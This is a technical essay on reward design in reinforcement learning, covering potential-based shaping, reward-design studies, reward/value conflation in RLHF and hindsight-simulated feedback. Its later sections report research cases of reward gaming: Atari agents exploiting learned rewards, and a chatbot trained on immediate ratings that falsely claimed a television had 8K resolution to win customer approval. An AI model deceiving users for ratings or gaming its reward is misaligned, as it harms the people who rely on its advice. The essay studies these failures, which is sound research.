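```
[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …
= γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)
```

Each potential between the first and the last appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so it cancels. If γ is below 1 and the run never ends, γᵀΦ(s_T) shrinks to zero and only −Φ(s₀) remains. The agent can't influence that term, because it is already in s₀ when it starts to choose. Every policy's utility from s₀ therefore changes by the same amount, and their ranking stays the same. Klassen notes that nearly optimal policies also stay nearly optimal, which matters because a learning agent rarely finds the best one.

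The action values change in the same way. Subtracting Φ(s) from both sides of the Bellman equation gives the Bellman equation of the shaped problem, so

```
shaped Q(s, a) = Q(s, a) − Φ(s)
```

All actions in a state lose the same amount, and every advantage is unchanged.

In the row of four positions, Klassen uses potentials of 0, 3, 6 and 9, and 9 for the goal, with γ = 1. The table shows what the moves between positions 3 and 4 earn under each scheme. In the last row, the agent collects the potential of the position it leaves:

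| Extra reward | Move forward | Move back | Round trip |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | −1 | −1 | −2 |
| 3 for moving forward | +2 | −1 | +1 |
| change in potential | +2 | −4 | −2 |
| the potential itself | +5 | +8 | +13 |

The agent earns 2 for moving forward under both the naive bonus and the change in potential, but only the change in potential subtracts the bonus when the agent retreats. Adding the potential itself is worse than the naive bonus, because the agent then earns a reward even for retreating.

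#### Why the form matters

Lecture slides from Brown University (2024) explain the undiscounted case with loops. If the agent returns to an earlier state, the extra rewards along the way must sum to zero, otherwise it could gain reward by repeating the loop. Similarly, when a walker returns to the starting point, the climbs and descents cancel, whatever the route. When the extra rewards cancel around every loop, their total between two states is the same by any route, so the designer could have written them as differences in potential.

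Ng and colleagues prove that any extra reward that isn't a change in potential will make a worse policy look best under some transitions. A designer who knows the transitions can safely use some of these rewards. In the running example at γ = 0.9, raising L's reward from 5 to 6 isn't a change in potential, but it does no harm because R is worth 9. The same increase would do harm if L's original reward were 4 and G leaked, leaving R worth 4.74. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation* (2022) extends the 1999 result by characterizing all the changes to a reward function that preserve the best policies.

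At γ = 1, discounting no longer shrinks the last potential toward zero, so the guarantee needs further conditions. Klassen's slides assume that every policy eventually reaches a single end state. With several end states, their potentials must be equal. If the −1 exit in Russell and Norvig's grid had a potential of 3 and the +1 exit a potential of 0, leaving by the −1 exit would be worth 2 and leaving by the +1 exit only 1, ignoring the step penalties. The agent would head for the wrong exit.

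The discount factor in the formula also has to match the agent's. Safety-Gymnasium's *Goal* tasks, a set of benchmark environments, pay an agent in proportion to how much closer to the goal it has come since the previous step, and charge it for moving away. This is the potential form with γ = 1. For an agent that discounts, the plain difference contains a remainder:

```
Φ(s′) − Φ(s) = [γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)] + (1 − γ)Φ(s′)
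```

The remainder adds a small fraction of a state's potential to the reward on every visit. If the potential is minus the distance to the goal, this is a slight penalty for being far away, which encourages the agent to move closer. If potentials are positive and reaching the goal ends the task, it would give the agent a slight incentive not to finish.

#### Choosing the potential

The best potential is the true utility of each state. In the row of positions, the utilities are 97, 98, 99 and 100, and the goal has 0. With these as potentials, every move forward earns 0, including the last, and every move back earns −2. These numbers are the advantages of the moves. Even an agent that looks only at the current step would go straight to the goal. The same four utilities would be a bad reward if the agent collected them on every visit, because it could earn nearly 100 per step by staying just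 short of the goal.

A designer who knew the utilities would not need learning. Ng and colleagues tried rough estimates of them in a grid where a move succeeds with probability 0.8 and otherwise goes in a random direction. One estimate was minus the number of squares to the goal divided by 0.8, and the other was half that amount.

In a second grid, the agent had to collect four numbered flags in order before going to the goal. Each flag raised the potential by a fifth of the estimated number of steps needed to reach the goal directly. Since the state recorded which flags the agent had collected, the agent could not earn the same increase twice. The boat's designers could have rewarded targets safely in a similar way, by recording progress around the lap in the state and making the potential depend on that progress.

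In 2003 Eric Wiewiora showed that shaping with a potential is equivalent to adding Φ(s) to the agent's initial action values. Given the same experience, an agent with a table of estimates makes the same corrections either way. So the potential is a first guess about utility, which experience can correct. For much the same reason, Sutton and Barto recommend putting knowledge about how to do a task into the initial estimates or the initial policy rather than the rewards. The equivalence is less exact with a neural network, and Knox lists the assumption that the agent uses a table among those that people often overlook.

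The theorem was more than twenty years old when Knox and his colleagues looked at how designers of driving agents used shaping. Of the eight papers with shaping that they examined closely, none used a recognized safe method or separated the shaping rewards from the true ones, and only two acknowledged the shaping. Knox recommends writing an unshaped reward function first and keeping any shaping in a separate function. The designer can then plot both returns during training and see whether the shaped return rises while the true one falls.

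### How experts write reward functions

Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023), in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, watched 30 people write reward functions. The participants came from four American research universities and had done research with reinforcement learning or passed a course that covered it in depth. Most were doctoral students. Each had an hour to choose a reward function, a learning algorithm and its settings, and talked aloud while working. Each received $40, plus $10 if their agent came in the top ten.

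The task, called Hungry Thirsty, takes place on a grid with food in one corner and water in another. An episode lasts 200 steps, and the aim is to spend as many of them as possible without hunger. The agent is hungry unless it ate on the previous step. It can eat only at the food and only when it isn't thirsty, and on each step it becomes thirsty with probability 0.1. Participants set four rewards, one for each combination of hunger and thirst. The true objective gives a reward of 1 whenever the agent isn't hungry and 0 otherwise.

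Any of the available algorithms could learn from that simple reward function, so participants didn't need to shape the reward, yet all except one did. Booth and colleagues coded the transcripts and found that 83% of participants chose rewards by judging how good each situation was compared with the others. Only 30% mentioned how rewards would add up.

One participant reasoned that being neither hungry nor thirsty was best, that avoiding thirst was better than avoiding hunger, and that having both was worst:

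| Situation | This participant's reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|
| hungry and thirsty | −1 | 0 |
| hungry, not thirsty | 0.3 | 0 |
| thirsty, not hungry | −0.35 | 1 |
| neither | 1 | 1 |

Under these rewards, the best policy is to stay at the water and drink forever. In the hardest layout of the smaller grid, food and water are nine steps apart. An agent that stays at the water earns 0.3 on most steps and −1 on the one in ten when it gets thirsty, or about 0.17 per step on average. A successful trip to the food earns 0.3 on each of the nine steps there, 1 on each of about ten steps of eating, and −1 on each of the nine steps back. That comes to about 3.7 over 28 steps, or 0.13 per step. Most trips would go worse, since the agent has only a 39% chance of reaching the food before it gets thirsty.

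A ranking of situations doesn't determine how large the gaps between rewards should be or where zero should lie, and the best policy depends on both. A reward function from Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009) also favours drinking as a step towards eating. It gives −0.01 for being hungry but not thirsty and −0.05 for being hungry and thirsty. Because these rewards are both negative, the agent has no reason to stay at the water.

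Booth and colleagues counted a reward function as valid if its best policy did as well on the true objective as the best policy under the true rewards. When food and water were in adjacent corners, 25 of the 30 functions passed. When they were in opposite corners, only 14 did, so 53% of the participants had failed to express the task. Knowing that rewards accumulate did not always help. One participant warned that an agent with a positive reward for being hungry but not thirsty would rather collect rewards at the water than look for food, but still gave that situation a reward of 0.5. This participant's function failed in the opposite corners.

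The study covers a single task and one hour of work, and several participants were undergraduates. The test also used each participant's own discount factor, γ, so some failures may come from too low a γ rather than from the rewards. Still, the grid had a clear objective and only four numbers to set, so designing its rewards was much easier than designing rewards for a car.

Trial and error is a weak safeguard against bad reward functions. In a separate survey of 24 practitioners, 92% had designed their latest reward function this way. Booth and colleagues trained Q-learning agents with 5,196 reward functions for Hungry Thirsty and ranked the functions by how well the agents did on the true objective. The rankings at discount factors of γ = 0.99 and γ = 0.8 had a correlation of only 0.07, so a designer who found a good function at one would know almost nothing about how well it worked at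 the other.

### How small a mistake can be

It would be reassuring if a little confusion between means and ends did only a little harm. Marklund and colleagues give an example in which it leads to the worst possible behaviour. They call things that people want for themselves terminal goals, and things that people want because they lead to something else instrumental goals. A proxy reward, the function the agent is actually trained on, conflates reward and value if it satisfies

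```
c × proxy(s) + k = (1 − β) r(s) + β V(s),   with c > 0 and 0 < β ≤ 1
```

Here r is the true reward, and V is the value of a state under the best policy, meaning the expected total by which future rewards exceed that policy's average. The agent maximizes average reward, so plain totals would be infinite. The constants c and k are included because rescaling all rewards, or adding the same amount to each, doesn't change which policy is best. The degree of conflation, β, is the weight on value, so at β = 1 the designer has used value as the reward.

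The example has three states:

| State | True reward | If the agent stays | If the agent moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| common | 0 | common | instrumental with probability ε, otherwise common |
| instrumental | −1 | instrumental | terminal |
| terminal | M | common | common |

Suppose ε = 0.01 and M = 100. The right policy always moves. A full round takes 102 steps on average, 100 of them in the common state, and earns 100 − 1 = 99. The average reward is 99/102, or about 0.97 per step.

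Now suppose the proxy is correct except at the instrumental state, where it gives x instead of −1. Under the proxy, an agent that stays there earns x per step, and an agent that keeps moving averages (x + 100)/102. Staying is better when x exceeds 100/101, or about 0.99. The agent then stays in the instrumental state forever and earns a true reward of −1 per step, the lowest average any policy can have. An error of less than 2 can cause this in a problem whose main reward is 100.

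The degree of conflation can be just as small. Setting the value of the common state to 0, the instrumental state has a value of about 97 and the terminal state about 99. The instrumental state is valuable because the terminal one is only a step away. Mixing these values into the rewards gives:

| β | Proxy at instrumental | Proxy at terminal | Best action at instrumental | True average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
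| 0 | −1 | 100 | move | 0.97 |
| 0.01 | −0.02 | 99.99 | move | 0.97 |
| 0.02 | 0.96 | 99.98 | move | 0.97 |
| 0.03 | 1.94 | 99.97 | stay | −1 |
| 1 | 97.06 | 99.03 | stay | −1 |

The switch comes at a β of about 0.0203. At that value, the proxy reward is still much higher for the terminal state than for the instrumental one, so a designer who checked the order of the rewards would see nothing wrong. But the agent can collect the smaller reward far more often, because it can spend all its time in the instrumental state and at most about 1% of it in the terminal one.

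Within this example, their first theorem shows that for any minimum degree of conflation, however small, every policy that is best under the proxy gets a true reward of −1 per step if M is large enough and ε is small enough. The threshold for β is roughly ε + 1/M, so a larger reward at the goal doesn't help. With M = 10,000 and ε still 0.01, the threshold drops to about 0.0102. Raising M also raises the value of the state just before the goal, and the proxy reward includes a share of that value at every step. By contrast, a fixed reward of +1 for the instrumental state causes trouble at M = 100 but not at M = 200.

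Potential-based shaping with the same values would avoid the problem. The agent would gain an extra 97 for moving from the common state to the instrumental one and an extra 2 for moving on to the terminal state, but it would lose 99 for returning to the common state. It would get no extra reward for staying in the instrumental state, so it would still lose 1 per step there.

Marklund and colleagues identify two properties that make an environment this sensitive:

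- Some states have a high reward, but the agent can't visit them often.
- Some states have a high value and the agent can visit them often, but their rewards are well below average.

Hungry Thirsty has both properties to some extent when food and water are far apart, because thirst keeps interrupting the agent's meals while the agent can stay at the water as long as it likes. The running example with L, R and G lacks the first property, because the agent can stay in G forever. Using the utilities 5, 9 and 10 as rewards in that example would still lead the agent to go right.

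The theorem covers only the three-state example, and Marklund and colleagues leave a more general one to future work. They also expect their definition to be too strict for real cases, since a proxy will rarely be an exact mixture of reward and value. They focus mainly on rewards that a program learns from people's choices, and they show that value can completely replace reward in that setting.

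## What is learned when people judge behaviour by its long-term value

A designer who can't write down a reward function may still be able to say which of two behaviours is better. Reward learning infers a reward function from such comparisons, and reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) then trains an agent on the inferred rewards. Paul Christiano and colleagues made the method popular in 2017 with simulated robots and video games, and OpenAI later used it to train InstructGPT and ChatGPT.

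*Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (Ibarz, Leike and colleagues, 2018) used human feedback to train agents on nine video games. A person watches pairs of clips of the agent's play, each about 1.7 seconds or 25 steps long, and says which clip is better, or that they are equally good. A neural network called the reward model gives every step a number, and training adjusts these numbers until they predict the person's choices. The agent learns to maximize the numbers, and its new play supplies more clips to compare. The schedule with the most feedback used 6,800 comparisons over 50 million steps, so people judged less than 1% of the agent's play.

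To predict a choice, the method gives each clip a score and compares the two scores:

```
P(person prefers clip 1) = 1 / (1 + exp(score of clip 2 − score of clip 1))
```

Equal scores give a probability of 0.5, a lead of 1 gives 0.73, and a lead of 4 gives 0.98. The formula does not specify what the score is. The preference model is the assumption that does.

### Three ways to score a clip

Take a clip that starts in state s₀, ends in state s_T and includes T actions. Researchers have proposed three scores for it:

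```
partial return      = r(s₀, a₀) + r(s₁, a₁) + … + r(s_T−1, a_T−1)
minus the regret    = A*(s₀, a₀) + A*(s₁, a₁) + … + A*(s_T−1, a_T−1)
bootstrapped return = r(s₀, a₀) + … + r(s_T−1, a_T−1) + V(s_T)
```

Partial return, the usual assumption in RLHF, counts only the rewards inside the clip. Regret adds up how much each action falls short of the best one, so it uses A*, the advantage under the best policy. Bootstrapped return is the partial return plus V(s_T), the total reward the person expects after the clip ends, correctly or not.

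Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward*, compare two clips from a task in which every step costs 1 until the agent reaches a goal. In one clip the agent takes two steps away from the goal, and in the other it takes two steps towards it. If both clips start five steps from the goal, the scores are:

| Clip | Partial return | Regret | Bootstrapped return |
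|---|---|---|---|
| two steps away | −2 | 4 | −2 − 7 = −9 |
| two steps towards | −2 | 0 | −2 − 3 = −5 |

People who judge the clips by partial return should be indifferent between them, while people who judge by regret or bootstrapped return should favour the agent that approaches the goal in 98% of choices.

Regret and bootstrapped return agree here because both clips start in the same state. Suppose instead that one agent starts three steps from the goal and walks away from it, while another starts ten steps away and heads straight for it. The first agent has a regret of 4 and a bootstrapped return of −7. The second has a regret of 0 but a bootstrapped return of −10, because it has further to go. People who judge the agents by their decisions would therefore prefer the second, while people who judge them by their prospects would prefer the first. The two models also treat luck differently.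 Buying a lottery ticket that wins raises the bootstrapped return, but it also adds to the regret because buying the ticket was a poor decision.

### Which model fits people's choices

*Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) tested partial return and regret on people recruited online. The participants learned a delivery game on a 10×10 grid. Reaching the destination earned $50, hitting a sheep cost $50, and each move had a small cost that depended on the road. They played the game and then compared 40 to 50 pairs of clips. After the researchers removed people who had misunderstood the task, 1,812 comparisons from 50 people remained.

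The researchers measured how well each model predicted choices it had not been fitted to. The average loss, where lower is better, was 0.69 for a coin toss, 0.62 for partial return and 0.57 for regret. These losses mean that people's actual choices were typically given a probability of about 50%, 54% and 57%. Regret was the better model, but neither came close to predicting individual choices.

There was also more direct evidence that people look beyond the rewards in a clip. Among pairs of clips with the same difference in partial return, people tended to prefer the clip in which the utility of the agent's state rose more. This measure subtracts the starting utility from the final one, so it can't show whether people consider the starting state, as regret requires, or only the final state. The participants also knew the rewards and had practised the game, which makes good decisions easier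 to recognize than in an unfamiliar task.

The choice of model mattered most when data were scarce. With fewer than about 100 comparisons, reward functions learned under the regret model led to near-optimal driving more often than those learned under the partial-return model, while with about 180 or more, both always did. But the researchers had collected a second batch of comparisons specifically to help the partial-return model, which without it had done worse than random behaviour.

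Partial return would have another weakness even if people did judge behaviour by it. When clips are the same length, adding the same amount to every reward changes both scores equally, so the predicted choices stay the same. Rewards of −1 and +1 per step can therefore fit the same comparisons, although an agent would hurry to the goal under the first and avoid it under the second.

### Advantages used as rewards

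Suppose people judge clips by regret, but a developer fits the usual partial-return model to their choices. The best-fitting values are then the advantages of the actions, which the developer mistakes for rewards.

If the learned advantages are exactly right, mistaking them for rewards doesn't change which policies are best. The best action in every state has an advantage of 0, and every other action has a negative advantage. The highest total reward available from any state is therefore 0, and an agent gets it only by choosing a best action every time. This holds for any discount factor γ. Shaping with the true utilities produces the same numbers, and as Knox and colleagues point out, an agent that has them doesn't need reinforcement learning, because it could pick the action with the highest number.

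Learned numbers contain errors, though, and the comparisons leave their zero point especially uncertain. In Russell and Norvig's grid, where each step gives a reward of −0.04, an agent that wanders forever has an average advantage of −0.04 per step, because the rises and falls in utility cancel over time. If every learned number is 0.05 too high, wandering averages 0.01 per step, and with γ = 1 the agent never leaves. If the numbers are far too low, the agent has a reason to take the nearest exit, even the bad one.

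In tests on 90 small grids with simulated preferences, Knox and colleagues compared an agent that treated the learned numbers as rewards with one that picked the action with the highest number. The two performed equally well in 1,005 of 1,080 runs. In 73 of the other 75, the researchers could predict which agent would do better from whether the highest total for any loop was positive or negative and whether the task was supposed to end.

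Extending clips past the end of a task, with a reward of 0 for each extra step, reduced the error in the zero point but did not remove it. Knox and colleagues conclude that confusing advantage with reward does little harm on average, which may explain why RLHF works as well as it does. They still warn against relying on this, because the error in the zero point can give an agent an arbitrary reason to finish or keep going.

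### Utilities used as rewards

The results are worse if people judge by bootstrapped return. Marklund and colleagues consider comparisons between two moves from the same state s, one to state x and the other to state y. The reward model, written r̂, depends only on the state and counts both states in each clip:

```
what the person compares:      r(s) + V(x)    with    r(s) + V(y)
what the reward model fits:    r̂(s) + r̂(x)    with    r̂(s) + r̂(y)
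```

The terms for s are the same on both sides and cancel, so the best fit has r̂(x) − r̂(y) = V(x) − V(y). If a chain of such comparisons links all the states, r̂ equals V plus a constant. This is the paper's second theorem. It assumes unlimited data, so collecting more comparisons can't solve the problem.

In the running example, a move to L has utility 5 and a move to R has utility 9, so someone who compares them by utility will usually choose R. The reward model then assigns R a reward that is 4 higher than L's, when R's actual reward is 5 lower.

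The third theorem applies this to the three-state example in which the agent can stay in an unpleasant state just before the goal. With a 1% chance of leaving the common state at each step, every best policy under the learned rewards gets the worst possible average, −1 per step, whenever the goal's reward exceeds about 1.01. Complete conflation therefore does this much damage at almost any goal reward, whereas slight conflation needed a large one.

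If reaching the goal gives a reward of 100, an agent that receives values as rewards earns about 97 for every step it stays in the state just before the goal. Using advantages as rewards instead would remove this incentive to stay. The advantage of staying is about −1.97, because the agent receives the state's reward of −1 and misses out on the 0.97 per step that the best policy earns on average.

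In an environment without chance, people who judge by regret would make the same choices between two moves from one state as people who judge by bootstrapped return. What the developer learns from those choices therefore also depends on the form of the reward model. A model that scores states has to give the states x and y the same numbers wherever the agent comes from, which leads to V. A model that scores actions could fit the same choices with advantages, or with advantages plus any amount that depends only on the starting state. Determining that amount requires comparisons between clips with different starting states.

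#### Learning rewards and expectations together

Marklund and Van Roy (2024), in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, propose fitting two functions to the choices, one for the rewards and one for what the person expects after the clip. They work out which combinations of judge and preference model recover a reward function that expresses what the person wants, given unlimited data:

| People judge by | Developer assumes partial return | Developer assumes regret | Developer assumes bootstrapped return |
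|---|---|---|---|
| partial return | yes | no | yes |
| regret, with correct beliefs | yes | yes | yes |
| regret, with mistaken beliefs | no | no | no |
| bootstrapped return | no | no | yes |

"No" means there is no guarantee. The beliefs are about how the environment works, and the regret rows assume that the agent knows how it works. Bootstrapped return also covers judges who use partial return, because the fit can set V to 0 everywhere, which leaves only the partial return.

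Separating rewards from expectations is most clearly useful when the person is wrong about the environment. Suppose someone wants a robot to reach a treasure on the right of a grid and mistakenly believes that a robot leaving on the left reappears on the right. This person will prefer clips in which the robot goes left. A developer who assumes that preferences reflect regret and that the person's beliefs are correct would infer that something on the left is rewarding. Learning the reward and V as separate functions puts the mistake in V and leaves the reward on the treasure.

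Marklund and Van Roy prove that this works if a reward function can express the person's goals, the person compares clips by imagining how each would continue, and the person expects a clip's influence on later events to fade. Someone who thinks that one bad move can ruin everything afterwards doesn't meet the last condition.

The comparisons also need enough variety. In the data for the second theorem above, r(s) cancels, so fitting two functions to those data would still reveal only V. Clips that end in the same state are more useful, because V(s_T) cancels and only the rewards remain. In a simulation on a 5×5 grid with one rewarding square, the method recovered the same rewards from two judges with different beliefs about the walls. It needed about 15,000 comparisons to reduce the typical error to 0.1, with rewards scaled from 0 to 1. It learned faster when the clips had a common end state.

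Even an error of 0.1 may be too large, because in the three-state example an error of about 0.02 on the same scale, at the state before the goal, is enough to keep the agent in that state. Marklund and colleagues similarly say that perfectly separating means from ends may be too difficult.

### Stuck on a ladder

Marklund and colleagues point to an early case in the Atari experiments. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, the agent has to get past a ladder to fetch a key, but the learned rewards were high at the top rung, so it stayed there indefinitely. They attribute this to rewards for states from which a person expects something good. They describe a similar case in *Private Eye*, where the agent moved left and right below the window in which a suspect was hiding. Sometimes it also jumped towards the suspect and missed. They think the agent was rewarded for almost catching the suspect, which they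 treat as a separate problem.

A person's expectations may not explain the ladder. Ibarz and colleagues saw persistent failures in these games only when they froze a reward model from a successful run and trained a new agent on it. They picked the model from the best of several runs, and only the experiments with simulated judges had several runs, which suggests that the judges in these cases were simulated. A simulated judge compares clips by the game's own score and doesn't consider later rewards. Ibarz and colleagues give imprecise timing as a cause. If a clip includes both a reward and the approach to it, the comparison doesn't show which step earned the reward, so the reward model may assign reward to the approach too. An agent can then get stuck in much the same way, even though the judge didn't consider later rewards.

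The experiments with human judges are better evidence that people reward the means to a goal. Although the contractors had instructions to judge only the outcome visible in the clip, in *Pong* and *Breakout* they gave priority to hitting the ball over scoring points, and the agent sometimes dropped the ball to get an easy hit on the restart. In games that required exploration, the human judge preferred clips in which the agent seemed to explore in particular directions. This created what Ibarz and colleagues call "reward pits", in which the agent repeated the same fruitless behaviour. In most of the games, however, human and simulated feedback gave similar results.

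The loopholes in the frozen reward models didn't last when people kept giving feedback. Once the agent began to exploit one, the judge saw clips of this behaviour and could mark them as bad. This depends on whether the judge can tell from a short clip that the agent is making no progress.

### Why chat models mostly escaped

Developers of chat models also use learned scores, but they usually apply them to one response at a time. Raters compare two responses to the same prompt, and a reward model learns from these comparisons to score responses. During training, the chat model writes a response, receives its score, and the episode ends, so nothing the user writes afterwards affects the return. Each token counts as a step within the response, but at the level of the conversation the optimisation is myopic, equivalent to setting γ = 0.

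A response therefore can't collect its score again and again, as the agent on the ladder could. The score also doesn't have to be a reward in the strict sense. If raters judge responses by where the conversation is likely to go, the score is close to an action value Q, and choosing the response with the highest Q is the right long-term decision. A farsighted score and a myopic optimiser make a good combination, as long as the raters' expectations are correct. (Raters may also miss consequences that appear only later.)

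Knox and colleagues made a version of this argument in 2023 about ChatGPT, DeepMind's Sparrow and similar systems. They found it odd that developers described the score as a reward but set γ to 0 in conversations with many turns, since rewards are supposed to add up across turns. If the score is an advantage instead, γ makes no difference, so developers don't need to assume it is 0, and their code stays the same. This is a simpler account of the training, but the human evidence for it comes from a delivery game, and people may judge written answers differently.

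### Training over whole conversations

The protection disappears if developers add up the same scores over a conversation. Suppose the only goal is to solve the user's problem, which is worth 1, and a good clarifying question makes a solution 80% likely. A rater who judges each response by the chance of eventual success might give the question 0.8 and the solution 1. These scores are useful for judging a single response, because they favour the question over a vague answer with a 30% chance of success. But when they are added up with γ = 1, one question followed by the solution earns 1.8, while five questions followed by the solution earn 5, so the model would learn to keep asking questions.

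Rewarding the change in the chance of success would avoid this. A question that raises the chance from 30% to 80% gets a reward of 0.5, and further questions that don't help get nothing. But comparisons between responses to the same prompt don't provide all the numbers needed to calculate this change. They show how much better one response is than another, but leave the general level of scores for each prompt arbitrary. That level doesn't affect the choice of a single response, but over several turns it could reward a model for steering the user towards prompts where all the scores happen to be high.

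The comparisons don't determine the discount factor γ either. Knox and colleagues noted in 2022 that the partial return of a one-step clip is a single reward, which is the same at every γ. A developer who moves from single responses to conversations must therefore choose γ without help from the data. In principle, a developer could use the regret model to infer a suitable γ and a reward function together, but the known method has to recompute approximate advantages each time the reward function changes during training, which is difficult for language models.

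Assmus, Zhang and Ying (2026), in *SP3O*, avoid the reward model. They assume that people compare clips by each clip's discounted rewards plus the action value of its last step. This value depends on how the policy in the clip would continue, so judges don't need to know the best policy. Several judges compare each pair. If nine out of ten prefer one clip, inverting the choice formula gives that clip a lead of ln 9, or about 2.2. The method uses this lead to make the actions in the preferred clip more likely.

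This method counts the value of the last state once, as a substitute for everything after the clip, rather than rewarding the agent with it on each visit, so the value does no harm. Assmus and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, learning from clips changes the policy in the same direction as learning from the original long-term objective. In their experiments, though, very short and very long clips both gave worse results.

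In simulated robot control and a language-model task, SP3O did better in most settings than three other methods that also work without a reward model, and its lead grew with the length of the task. The results are encouraging for long tasks, but they don't directly test the confusion between reward and value, because the methods differ in several ways, including the use of short clips, and any of these could explain part of the gain.

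### The discount factor of the person

Similar problems arise in inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward function from a person's behaviour rather than from comparisons. An observer has to assume how much the person discounts the future, and a wrong assumption changes the inferred rewards.

In the running example, suppose an observer wants to know what one step in G is worth to someone, and varies the payment at L until the person is indifferent between L and R. The person's discount factor is 0.8 and a step in G is worth 1, so R is worth 4 and the person is indifferent when L pays 4. The observer, who knows none of this, calls the reward at G g and solves for it:

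| Discount factor the observer assumes | Equation | Inferred reward at G |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | g = 4 | 4 |
| 0.8 (correct) | 4g = 4 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 9g = 4 | 0.44 |

An observer who overestimates the person's patience concludes that the person doesn't care much about G. This mistake also affects choices that have nothing to do with patience. An assistant that uses the inferred reward of 0.44 would move the person from G to a state worth 0.5 per step, halving the person's benefit at every step.

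Such errors are an example of misspecification, a wrong assumption about how a person's behaviour follows from their rewards. Skalse and Abate's *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) is about this problem, and *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (2024) covers people for whom no single discount factor is correct.

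Suppose a person takes 10 now over 15 one step later, but plans to wait for the 15 when both are at least five steps away. An observer knows that the earlier prize is worth 10 and assumes γ = 0.9. If the observer sees only the choice made at the last moment, they will infer that the later prize is worth less than 10/0.9, or about 11.1, but if they see only the plan made five steps ahead, they will infer that it is worth more than 11.1. The inferred reward therefore depends on when the observer looks, even though the person values the later prize at 15 both times.

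## When approval now and benefit later differ

A farsighted score for a single response is a good training signal only if the rater's expectations are correct, and nothing tests those expectations when people rate chatbots. The user gives a rating when the conversation ends, and the developer trains on it. The consequences come later, when the user buys the product, sends the message or hands in the essay.

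The rating serves as the system's reward for the conversation. What the conversation does for the person is closer to a utility, because it includes everything that follows. A person who tries to rate the benefit therefore has to forecast part of it:

```
benefit = worth of the conversation itself + V(s)
rating  = worth of the conversation itself + forecast of V(s) after reading the messages
```

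Here s is the person's situation after the conversation, and V(s) is its utility. A chatbot can raise the rating by helping the person into a better situation, which also raises the benefit. It can also raise the rating by making the forecast more optimistic, which doesn't raise the benefit. Training on ratings rewards both equally. An error that the chatbot can enlarge will grow as training continues, whereas errors that come only from raters guessing badly might average out over many ratings.

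*RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which a customer wants the cheapest of three televisions that has 8K resolution. Options A and C have 8K and cost $1,860 and $1,438, respectively. Option B costs $1,010, but its listing doesn't give a resolution. Only the chatbot can see the listings. A chatbot trained on immediate ratings said that B had 8K resolution, and the customer, played by a language model, bought it.

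Liang and colleagues score such a purchase from −1 to 1. Buying nothing scores 0 and buying something without the required feature scores −1. Any other purchase scores the lowest price of a suitable option divided by the price paid. If q is the probability that B has 8K resolution after all, the expected scores are:

```
buy B:   q × 1 + (1 − q) × (−1)              = 2q − 1
buy C:   q × (1,010/1,438) + (1 − q) × 1     = 1 − 0.30q
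```

B is the better purchase only if q is above about 0.87. A customer who hears that the listing gives no resolution would probably choose C. The false claim moves the customer's estimate of q close to 1 without changing the television. The customer then expects a score of 1 and rates the chatbot accordingly.

### Rating after the consequences

Reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation (RLHS) postpones the rating. After the customer talks to the chatbot and makes a decision, a world model, a program that predicts what happens next, simulates the outcome. The evaluator sees this outcome before giving feedback. The conversation still influences what the customer buys, but it no longer influences the prediction of how the purchase turns out, as long as the world model isn't given the conversation.

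The evaluator knows more when scoring a consultation in RLHS than in ordinary RLHF. Training still uses only one score for each consultation, so the optimisation is just as myopic.

Liang and colleagues tried the method on shopping, restaurant recommendations and advice about online courses. Each task had ten categories, such as laptops or Italian restaurants. Each consultation offered three options, each with a price and eight features that could be present, absent or unspecified. The advisers were two small language models, Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B. The larger Llama-3.1-70B played the customer, the evaluator and the world model, so no human ratings went into the training. For each task the researchers collected 11,000 comparisons, in which the simulated customer visited two stores and chose the chatbot that had given better service. In the main version, called partial hindsight, the customer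 learned whether the purchase met the requirement before choosing.

The shopping results for Llama-2-7B are below, with satisfaction rescaled to between −1 and 1. Direct preference optimization (DPO) learns directly from the comparisons, while PPO uses a reward model.

| Training method | Feedback | Satisfaction | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | immediate | 0.95 | −0.51 |
| DPO | partial hindsight | 0.35 | 0.18 |
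| PPO | immediate | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| PPO | partial hindsight | 0.41 | 0.18 |

With immediate feedback, satisfaction rose during training while utility fell. Nearly all customers gave the top rating, even though their utility was −0.71, far below the 0 they would have got by leaving the store empty-handed. Hindsight feedback made average utility positive but lowered satisfaction from 0.97 to 0.41, or from about 4.9 to 3.8 on the original five-point scale.

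#### The test with people

The researchers then recruited 200 people online to use two versions of Llama-3-8B, one trained on immediate feedback and the other on partial hindsight. Ten people used each version in each of ten shopping scenarios. Participants received a requirement such as 8K resolution, asked the chatbot about features or prices, decided whether to buy, and then rated the chatbot. Buyers next learned whether the item met the requirement. Everyone gave a second rating, and buyers chose whether to keep or return the item. The regret rate is the share who returned it.

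| Measure | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained on hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| immediate rating (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| rating in hindsight (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| true utility (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| regret rate | 0.64 | 0.23 |

People gave the two chatbots similar immediate ratings, though one chatbot left people worse off than if they had bought nothing. Liang and colleagues found no significant correlation between a person's immediate rating and the utility of their purchase for the chatbot trained on immediate feedback (p = 0.47), but they did find one for the other chatbot (p = 0.0005).

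The participants were shopping for an assigned feature with none of their own money at stake, and the typical session lasted five minutes. The setting is artificial, but anyone can check whether the television has 8K resolution, an advantage that studies of real advice lack. Within this setting, the experiment clearly shows that a developer could train a product on ratings and make it harmful even as the ratings improved.

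### How far to trust a simulated outcome

World models make mistakes, but Liang and colleagues argue that these mistakes don't depend on what the chatbot said, so the chatbot has no incentive to distort people's expectations. They also tested a weaker world model, using the chatbot's own model in place of the large one. With PPO, true utility fell only from 0.18 to 0.12, still far above the −0.71 from immediate feedback.

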